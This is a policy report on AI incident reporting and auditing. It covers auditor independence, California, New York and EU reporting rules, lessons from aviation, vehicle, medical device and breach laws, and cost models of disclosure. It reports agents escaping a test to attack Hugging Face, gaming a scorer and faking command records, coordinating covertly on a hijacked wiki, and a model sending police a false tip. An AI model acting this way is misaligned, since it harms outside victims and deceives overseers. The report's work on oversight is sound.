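An auditor that a developer pays has a reason to keep the developer happy. Suppose it makes £1m a year in profit from one client and expects to keep that client for five more years. A harsh report that raises the chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points would cost it £1m in expected profit. Developers could also shop around for a lenient auditor.

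METR avoids this conflict because donations fund its work, so it doesn't depend on developers' fees. It raised commitments of around $71m in the six months to August 2026. It accepts free use of developers' models, but it depends on developers mainly for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged in the Anthropic assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

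Some evidence suggests that this dependence affects what METR publishes. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes an earlier pilot with several companies, METR explains that the need for good working relationships influenced the project's design. METR offered participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without public notice. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers still can't account for the claims it left out.

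Personal ties can matter as much as money. One member of METR's Anthropic team had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the problem goes much further than one person, and that METR itself would probably have to step aside if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence requirements for accountants in an audit.

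Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The essay appeared in September, before METR published its criticism of the August risk report. The criticism suggests that METR is independent, since a captured evaluator would probably have left "not yet by a factor of 2" unchallenged. The objections about size and authority are harder to answer. The assessment took roughly half a person-year, and METR could not insist on the check of computing power when Anthropic dropped it.

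To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that supervises the accountants of listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR and other organisations that evaluate AI, and two work for the insurer AIUC. Some of them could therefore benefit if developers had to undergo more audits, although the proposed supervisor would also constrain the evaluators.

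An insurer has a more direct interest in an accurate audit, because it pays if the auditor misses something. It might commission an audit before setting a premium, but it would have little reason to share the results with competing insurers or the public. A government could instead charge all developers a fee and assign the auditors itself, so no developer could choose or dismiss its own. The auditor would still need a legal right to the log, because the developer could otherwise refuse to show it.

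## What must developers now report to regulators, and what stays out of view?

An auditor usually has no legal right to see a developer's incident log, but some regulators can now require developers to report the most serious incidents. In December 2026, reporting rules for AI developers were in force in California and the EU, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in January. California officials said their law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required a report.

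### The rules side by side

California's law, usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The legal database CounselStack reproduces the reporting section in full. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York's RAISE Act borrows much of SB 53's wording. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the two laws, as they stood in January 2026, differ mainly in their deadlines, registration rules and whistleblower protections. Fischer and Presta report that the Illinois law, SB 315, has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's and essentially the same definition of an incident.

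Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice adds fixed deadlines. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes these deadlines and the possible fines.

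| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, with the same definition | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Without undue delay; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
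| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Penalty | Civil penalties | Civil penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law | Summaries of risks from internal use are confidential | The Commission may confirm that it has a report without releasing it |
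| Who else may see it | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies; an anonymised yearly summary starts in 2027 | Other government bodies, including the attorney general | Authorities outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement |

The EU has postponed some of its AI rules, but not these. Asym Intel's *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026) reports that legislators agreed in May to delay the requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include credit scoring systems, until December 2027 or later.

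### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the Hugging Face breach with the definition that all three states use. That definition covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1bn in damage. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so none of the three applies. Even the theft of a model or a loss of control counts under these three categories only if it causes harm.

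The fourth category covers models that deceive their developers, and an incident must meet three conditions. One is that the model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task. METR's later findings strengthen the case for deception, because the agents were trying to get their answers past the test's scorer and some faked records of their own commands. OpenAI could still argue that a scorer measures performance and isn't a control.

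The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing whether agents could carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment, and apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition.

The last condition, that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds something to that risk, and a break-in that hurt nobody falls far short of mass casualties, so the state's reading is reasonable. The best argument against it is that about 700 agents joined an attack nobody had ordered, which is more worrying than the cost of the damage. But METR published that figure six weeks after the attack, and a developer has to decide whether an incident is reportable long before outsiders have the facts to challenge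 its decision.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener before signing Wiener's narrower SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers this a mistake. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) calls SB 53 a critical first step, but concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

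New York's shorter deadline would not have changed the outcome, because its definition of a reportable incident is the same. Speed wasn't the main problem either. If the breach had been reportable everywhere and the deadlines had run from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff connected their investigation to Hugging Face's, OpenAI would have had until 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California. It told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines would have passed.

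A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also never starts for incidents the developer overlooks. Anthropic took about two months to discover that a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Even if the tip had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have started only after that discovery. In a large company, it may be unclear whose discovery counts. An OpenAI team saw the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about it.

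### Two ways to escape the EU rule

The AI Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences. The definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta point out that the Hugging Face breach arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The code of practice gives developers five days to report such breaches. OpenAI has signed the whole code, so it would find it harder than a non-signatory to argue that the breach didn't count.

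It is also unclear whether the Act covers the model involved. According to TNW, the duty to report applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. MLex (2026) reports that this exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test into real systems. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, said this was "not enough for legal certainty".

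There is a reasonable legal case that the Act covers unreleased models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume the Act exempts models they keep in-house. Kwon and Casper explain one way it could apply. A company that supplies an AI system for its own use puts that system "into service" under the Act. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. A model usually needs tools and connections to do useful work inside a company, so most working agents would qualify. This argument is stronger for an agent that writes a developer's code every day than for one being tested, as OpenAI's agents were.

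Writing in the legal publication Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article when they doubt that the definition covers even the Hugging Face breach. Either way, an incident could plausibly escape the rule if an unreleased model broke out of a test and read another company's source code without changing it, and its developer hadn't signed the code of practice. Nobody would be hurt, no infrastructure would fail, and the developer could say it was only testing.

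OpenAI has responded differently to two other incidents. In the spring its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts over two months and passed messages to one another. Outside researchers found them, and OpenAI confirmed the incident in September. The agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so TNW sees no obvious deadline for a report. OpenAI still filed a report, and the Commission confirmed receiving it but would not give the date, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

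The other incident involved RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission said OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

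The AI Office can also ask questions without waiting for a report. By September, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office questioned both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the inquiry raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

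In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Full answers would give the Commission the kind of total that California's attorney general says OpenAI gave the state. A company that supplies incomplete information risks a fine, but only if the Commission discovers the omission.

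### Facts a regulator needs before it can ask

A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company, demands information, checks whether the company complied and then enforces the law. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence breaks down when a company uses a model only in its own business. Whether the law applies may depend on how much computing power went into training the model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. The company has these facts, and the regulator may be unable to demand them until it establishes that the law applies.

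Suppose an investment firm trains a very large model and uses it only to write its own trading software. No customers complain about the model and no outside researchers test it. If a regulator suspects the model is large enough to fall under the law, the regulator has to ask the firm how much computing power the training used. The firm can reply that the regulator has no authority to ask until it shows that the law applies.

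The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. But the department can't request them from a developer it doesn't know about. The bill would also ban developers from releasing systems without complying, but the ban wouldn't affect systems they never release.

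New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. These filings give the regulator a starting list of companies. California has no register, so officials there have to work out which companies the law covers.

For now, California probably loses little by not having a register, since nobody needs one to identify OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as frontier developers. A register would be more useful for finding a company that had trained a large model without announcing it. New York's register lists developers but not their internal models, so if it had existed in July 2026, it could have listed OpenAI without revealing the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

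Both states also require large developers to submit confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California expects these every three months, but the law lets a developer set another "reasonable schedule", according to Cal OES's reporting portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers must also review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. The regulator receives the summaries without the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no provision in either law for checking the summaries independently.

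A summary can also go out of date quickly, because an internal model may change without a formal release. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a developer assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but each change may have been too small to require disclosure under the criteria the developer sets for itself.

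The EU code requires a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, but the developer decides which changes are material. For models used only internally, the AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, because the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market. Uuk describes an open letter asking the EU to develop its own capacity to verify developers' self-declarations.

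Employees can tell regulators about models that regulators would not otherwise know to ask about. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

An authority with general powers of investigation may not need to show that an AI law covers an incident before investigating it. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI even though the state considered the breach below SB 53's threshold. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the subpoena sought more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. But the attorney general opened the investigation after a public hack that the victim had noticed. Investigators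 may have no reason to look into an incident that stays inside a developer's own network.

### What a filed report contains

A report under SB 53 can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

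California would have learned little about the Hugging Face breach from those four items. Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would want to know, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had and whether there had been earlier warnings. Even METR's investigation did not cover any earlier warnings. A regulator with only a short statement would need separate investigative powers to learn these details.

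Evidence may also disappear before an investigation begins, as the agents' first message board did when OpenAI's staff rebuilt a service. LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) points out that state laws do not specify what evidence developers must keep or what investigation must follow a report.

Members of the public can also report incidents through California's portal, so a victim such as Hugging Face could presumably use it. But the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports and may leave the others unread, even though victims sometimes notice an incident before the developer does.

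The EU expects more detail. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, and its spokesperson told reporters companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take.

### The federal position

As of 30 November 2026, no federal law clearly required AI companies to report incidents in which their agents broke out of a test, according to Fischer and Presta. After Anthropic's October announcement, the White House told developers to disclose such incidents immediately, but it had no clear statutory duty to enforce. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Duball describes this framework as self-regulatory.

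Federal agencies can still investigate. Duball mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Prosecutors have a harder task, because the main federal law against hacking requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access. Fischer and Presta argue that when an AI system acts on its own, it is hard to identify a responsible party.

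Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, thinks Congress could plausibly set up a mandatory incident-reporting regime. Thallam blames the recent failures on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented.

A federal reporting law could reduce what California receives. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require a report to the state. A developer that chose this option could report only to the federal government, and California would depend on federal officials for the information.

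### What insurers and auditors get

The reporting laws give insurers and auditors no right to see individual reports. California may send these reports to "appropriate state agencies", which might include its insurance regulator, but not to an insurer that wants to price a policy. An auditor has to ask the developer for a copy.

From 2027, California's yearly summary will contain anonymised, combined information about the incidents the state has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Insurers will probably get little from it. The law doesn't require figures on how much the models were used, so insurers won't be able to calculate an incident rate. Some information will be almost a year old when it appears, too old to be much use for products that change every few months. The first summary may not include any of the 2026 breakouts,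 since Fischer and Presta found that none had clearly met the reporting threshold.

A count of only the worst incidents can also hide a real improvement. Suppose agents escape their limits 100 times a year and one escape in 50 injures somebody, so developers report two incidents. The next year, better safeguards halve the number of escapes, and the expected number of reports falls to one. If injuries occur independently, the probability of two or more reports is still:

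1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1) ≈ 0.26

The summary has about a one-in-four chance of showing no improvement, even though the risk has halved. An insurer that could see all the escapes would be very unlikely to miss the improvement.

Insurers may benefit indirectly, because SB 53's reporting section doesn't stop a developer from sharing its own reports. Before offering cover, an insurer could ask for every report the developer filed in the past year. These would probably be more reliable than a sales presentation, since the developer would have given the same account to a regulator. But having no reports would be weak evidence of safety, because most or all of the losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI may have fallen below the reporting threshold.

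An auditor that a developer has already given access could compare the developer's incident log with the reports it filed. The auditor might find that the developer left out a reportable incident or played down what staff had written at the time. METR made a similar comparison with Anthropic's risk report.

The bookkeeper's forty misdirected payments fall far below all of these thresholds, so an insurer that wants to price such losses still has to get the data from the bookkeeper and the developer.

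## When does a developer have reason to report an incident?

A developer has a financial reason to report an incident when it expects staying silent to cost more than reporting. Reporting laws affect both costs, but the developer often learns of the incident first and decides whether it meets the legal definition. Pilots, carmakers, medical device makers and hacked companies face similar choices, and some of their reporting systems work much better than others.

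### Disclosure against silence

Suppose an AI agent has damaged a customer's systems and nobody outside the developer knows the cause. Disclosure would cost the developer $20m in lawsuits, a delayed product and damage to its reputation. If it stays silent, there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody finds out, and the penalty for not reporting is $1m. These figures are illustrative. In the simplest version, the developer reports if:

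chance of being found out × penalty + benefit of reporting > cost of disclosure

If reporting brings no benefit, the left side is 0.3 × $1m, or $300,000, and the right side is $20m. The penalty would have to exceed about $67m for the left side to be larger.

This version makes silence look too cheap, because a developer that gets caught still faces the lawsuits and bad publicity it hoped to avoid. It may also lose the trust of customers who would have forgiven the incident but not the concealment. A fuller version is:

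expected cost of silence = chance of being found out × (cost of disclosure + penalty + lost trust)

With no loss of trust, that comes to 0.3 × $21m, or $6.3m. Silence is still much cheaper, but changing one figure at a time can reverse the result:

| Change | Expected cost of silence | Cost of disclosure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.3m | $20m | Silence |
| Penalty rises to $50m | $21m | $20m | Reporting |
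| Chance of being found out rises to 96% | $20.2m | $20m | Reporting |
| Concealment would also cost $50m in lost trust | $21.3m | $20m | Reporting |
| Cost of disclosure falls to $400,000 | $420,000 | $400,000 | Reporting |

Loss of trust can therefore outweigh a fine. A bank that learns its supplier hid a failure might cancel a contract worth far more than $1m. A large fine can also be reason enough to report. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would be $300m for a developer with sales of $10bn, but the developer has to believe a regulator would impose something close to that. Reporting may also bring benefits, such as cheaper insurance, but in the starting case they would have to be worth $13.7m to justify it.

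Developers have the least reason to report near misses, because there is no victim to complain. If disclosing a near miss would cost $500,000, and hiding it would cost $1.5 million if discovered, a 2 per cent chance of discovery makes the expected cost of silence only $30,000. Yet most of the lessons may come from near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1 per cent caused major harm.

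### Obeying the rule and revealing little

A developer can also comply with a reporting law and still tell the regulator very little, for example by reading the definition of an incident narrowly. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers responded when it was unclear which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. They denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and argued that the problems did not affect safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

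A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident gives the developer no reason to look harder for incidents. Weak logging can also make a company appear safer. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes than one without it because it knows about more of them.

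Companies can also keep their findings confidential by putting lawyers in charge of the investigation. In the US, attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for an expected lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this works after cyberattacks, using 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

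Several lawyers changed their practice after a 2020 ruling involving the bank Capital One made them doubt that they could keep such reports out of court. *Privilege Under Pressure*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, finds that some courts remain sceptical of claims that these reports are privileged. A ruling meant to give claimants more evidence can therefore reduce what is available to them, because companies stop writing it down.

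Insurers helped create this arrangement. Litigation was among the largest costs of early data breaches, so insurers brought lawyers in quickly. One investigator said that many of the emergency numbers on cyber policies go straight to a law firm. Lawyers who specialised in breaches and got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to prevent a written report. But many lawyers refuse to give written findings even to insurers, for fear of losing the legal protection. JD Supra, a legal publisher, carries similar advice about sharing findings with regulators.

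The lawyers have a reasonable defence, since investigators' early theories are often wrong and a careless sentence can look like an admission of fault. Many lawyers said that clients could get security advice orally. Investigators replied that staff leave, and that IT teams struggle to get money for improvements without a written recommendation. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, but they spoke to lawyers from 70 per cent of the firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers.

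Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers instead encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major AI claim. Customers might worry that the report would help someone sue them, so the requirement would work better if the law limited how plaintiffs could use the report.

### Why pilots report and railways mostly don't

In October 1974, United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed a TWA crash that December, but shared it only within the company. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA soon asked NASA to run the system because it recognised that its power to punish people would discourage reports.

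Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the part with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. A person who broke a rule can avoid a fine or licence suspension by reporting within 10 days. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must be inadvertent and must not involve a crime or an accident, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years.

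NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of 2023 it had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts. A later issue of its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, gives a total above 2.3 million reports. People probably report this much largely because they are protected from penalties and because the reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. NASA also promises confidentiality, and AOPA quotes the programme's assurance that it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

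The reports are still incomplete. The FAA acknowledges that awareness and motivation vary between groups, and that some people report mainly to reduce their own culpability. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The totals are also a poor measure of safety. Reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. ASRS is good for finding hazards, such as a confusing runway marking, but insurers cannot use it to estimate how often those hazards cause problems.

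NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on ASRS. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA's independence was evidently not enough without the companies' support. The FAA involved the aviation industry early in designing ASRS, and it runs some of its other reporting programmes with trade unions.

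Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and there are almost no unions. The model also addresses pilots' fear of losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to suspend. But most of the developer's $20m cost comes from lawsuits, delay and bad publicity, and no regulator can prevent the publicity.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

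NHTSA's order, first issued in 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any point within 30 seconds of impact. A company has to report once it receives notice of a crash that may qualify, even if it has not verified the information or disagrees with it. This makes the reports more complete, because a company cannot wait until it is convinced the information is correct. But after filing, it has no duty to seek further details.

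Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. NHTSA withholds these fields from the public version until its chief counsel decides whether the request is justified. Without them, an outsider can count the crash but may be unable to tell whether the software caused it.

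NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rules in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Less serious crashes go into monthly reports. According to the Automotive Service Association, crashes of driverless vehicles that cause less than $1,000 of damage may no longer need a report, and normally only one company has to report each crash. Removing duplicates makes the data easier to use, but because of the damage threshold, a fall in reports after June 2025 does not prove that driving became safer.

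Consumer Reports criticises the changes for doing little about under-reporting by companies (*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, 2025). NHTSA has considered a permanent rule that would also require companies to report mileage and fleet sizes, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*.

### Medical devices and missed deadlines

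American law gives manufacturers of medical devices 30 days to tell the regulator, the FDA, about malfunctions, deaths and serious injuries. Researchers compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report. They covered 4.4 million reports between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

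| When the report arrived | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 15.5% |

BMJ Group says that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but about 685,000 of these had no usable date. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes them more accurately. About 600,000 reports are known to have been late, which is still serious because they include 1,004 deaths.

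Most manufacturers seem able to meet the deadline, since three of the 3,028 companies filed more than half of the late reports. The researchers could not tell why companies reported late, but according to MedTech Dive, they warned that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to think the FDA tolerates lateness. The article also says Philips accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA about crumbling foam in its breathing machines. Philips eventually recalled more than 15 million of them.

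The BMJ study measures late reports, so it does not cover events that nobody reported. Surveys of health workers give some idea of those. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools such surveys and finds that about 45 per cent of respondents had encountered a harmful event involving a device, but only 17 per cent had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of surveys with widely varying results, so they do not give a precise reporting rate, but they do suggest that many events never reach a regulator.

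A legal duty to report incidents helps but is not enough. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. An editorial published with the BMJ study argues for searching routine health records for signs of harm, so that regulators don't have to wait for someone to report it. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that samples logs.

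### What breach-notification laws achieved

All fifty US states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. These laws offer the best evidence on whether compulsory disclosure reduces harm, because states adopted different versions at different times. A 2011 study, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, used identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of about 6.1 per cent.

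Maximum penalties for failing to disclose a data breach were often low. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, 2011) lists limits of $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas and $500,000 in Florida, though many states set no maximum. A $10,000 fine would hardly affect a company's decision if disclosure would cost it millions.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) separated the effects of different provisions by comparing states that adopted them with a weighted mix of states that had not. Basic disclosure rules and a right for individuals to sue had small effects. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator cut identity-theft reports by about 10 per cent, while laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches raised those reports by 4 per cent. Perhaps people who receive too many harmless warnings ignore the serious ones. If so, AI near misses should go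 to a body that can sort them, and customers should hear only about the incidents that affect them.

Exemptions also created loopholes. Some states did not require companies to report a breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole. A rule that exempts AI incidents "during testing" could similarly let developers avoid reporting an incident in which the agent had already left the test environment.

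These studies measure harm to consumers, so we can't use them to estimate what share of breaches companies reported. Opinion on the laws is also divided. *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* (Vaaler, 2023) lists reasons to doubt them, including that companies may accept the risk and insure against liability instead of improving their security.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour limits how a report can be used against whoever filed it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a safe harbour could overcome developers' fear of lawsuits. It also recommends penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI proposes pilot schemes to encourage early and candid reports. Trout and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for the rest, modelled on the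 Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Suppose that lawsuits make up $12m of the developer's $20m disclosure cost. A safe harbour that blocked all of them would cut the cost of reporting to $8m. Silence would still cost less, at an expected $6.3m, but a 40 per cent chance of being found out would raise that to $8.4m. A safe harbour therefore works best when the developer also has good reason to expect to be found out.

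The objection is that some of the $12m would have gone to people the agent harmed. If reporting an incident cancels their claims, they bear their own losses, and the developer has less reason to prevent the next incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed US framework in which government evaluators could not block a model's release. It treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the developer's other duties.

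A narrower safe harbour could protect the report but let victims sue using other evidence. Schwarcz and colleagues note that US law already does something similar for operators of critical infrastructure, who keep any existing legal privilege when they report certain cyberattacks to the federal government. They would go further and make investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer directed it, while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence. Victims would keep their claims, but a developer would save much less than $12m, because a lawyer who knows about an incident can look for evidence elsewhere.

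The case for strong protection is best for near misses, because there is no victim to compensate and the developer is otherwise very unlikely to report. Wei and Heim describe a consensus among researchers that developers should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. The case is much weaker for severe harm, because victims need compensation and the incident is more likely to be discovered anyway. ASRS similarly excludes accidents and deliberate violations.

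A single reporting system may struggle to support both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible. Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both are rare, because the two aims call for opposite rules, and they suggest running separate systems. A developer might still worry that a confidential report to one agency would alert another, so the law would have to specify what the agencies may share.

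### Employees, customers and victims

The chance of being found out depends on how many people outside the developer's management can report an incident. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that an employee reveals it, a 10 per cent chance that a customer or victim does and an 8 per cent chance that a researcher or journalist does. If these are independent, the overall chance is:

1 − (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.92) ≈ 30 per cent

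If better protection raised the employee's figure to 40 per cent, the total would rise to about 50 per cent. The expected cost of silence would then be about $10.5m, which is still less than the full $20m cost of disclosure but more than the $8m that remains under the safe harbour.

Whistleblowers matter most for incidents inside a developer's own network, where there may be no victim to notice them. California protects some employees who report such risks, but legal protection may not remove their fear. Wei and Heim report that people worry about being identified even when a system is anonymous, which is understandable if only five people knew about the incident. Anonymous tips are also harder to investigate, because the regulator may be unable to ask follow-up questions. And employees can report only what they know, so if a company divides information between teams, there may be nobody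 who can describe the whole incident.

Customers usually complain to the business they dealt with. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81 per cent of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a public authority. The bookkeeper's clients would complain to the bookkeeper, who might not pass the complaints on.

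Several independent sources can produce a much fuller record. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's records. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a similar mix for AI, with compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports and a channel for the public.

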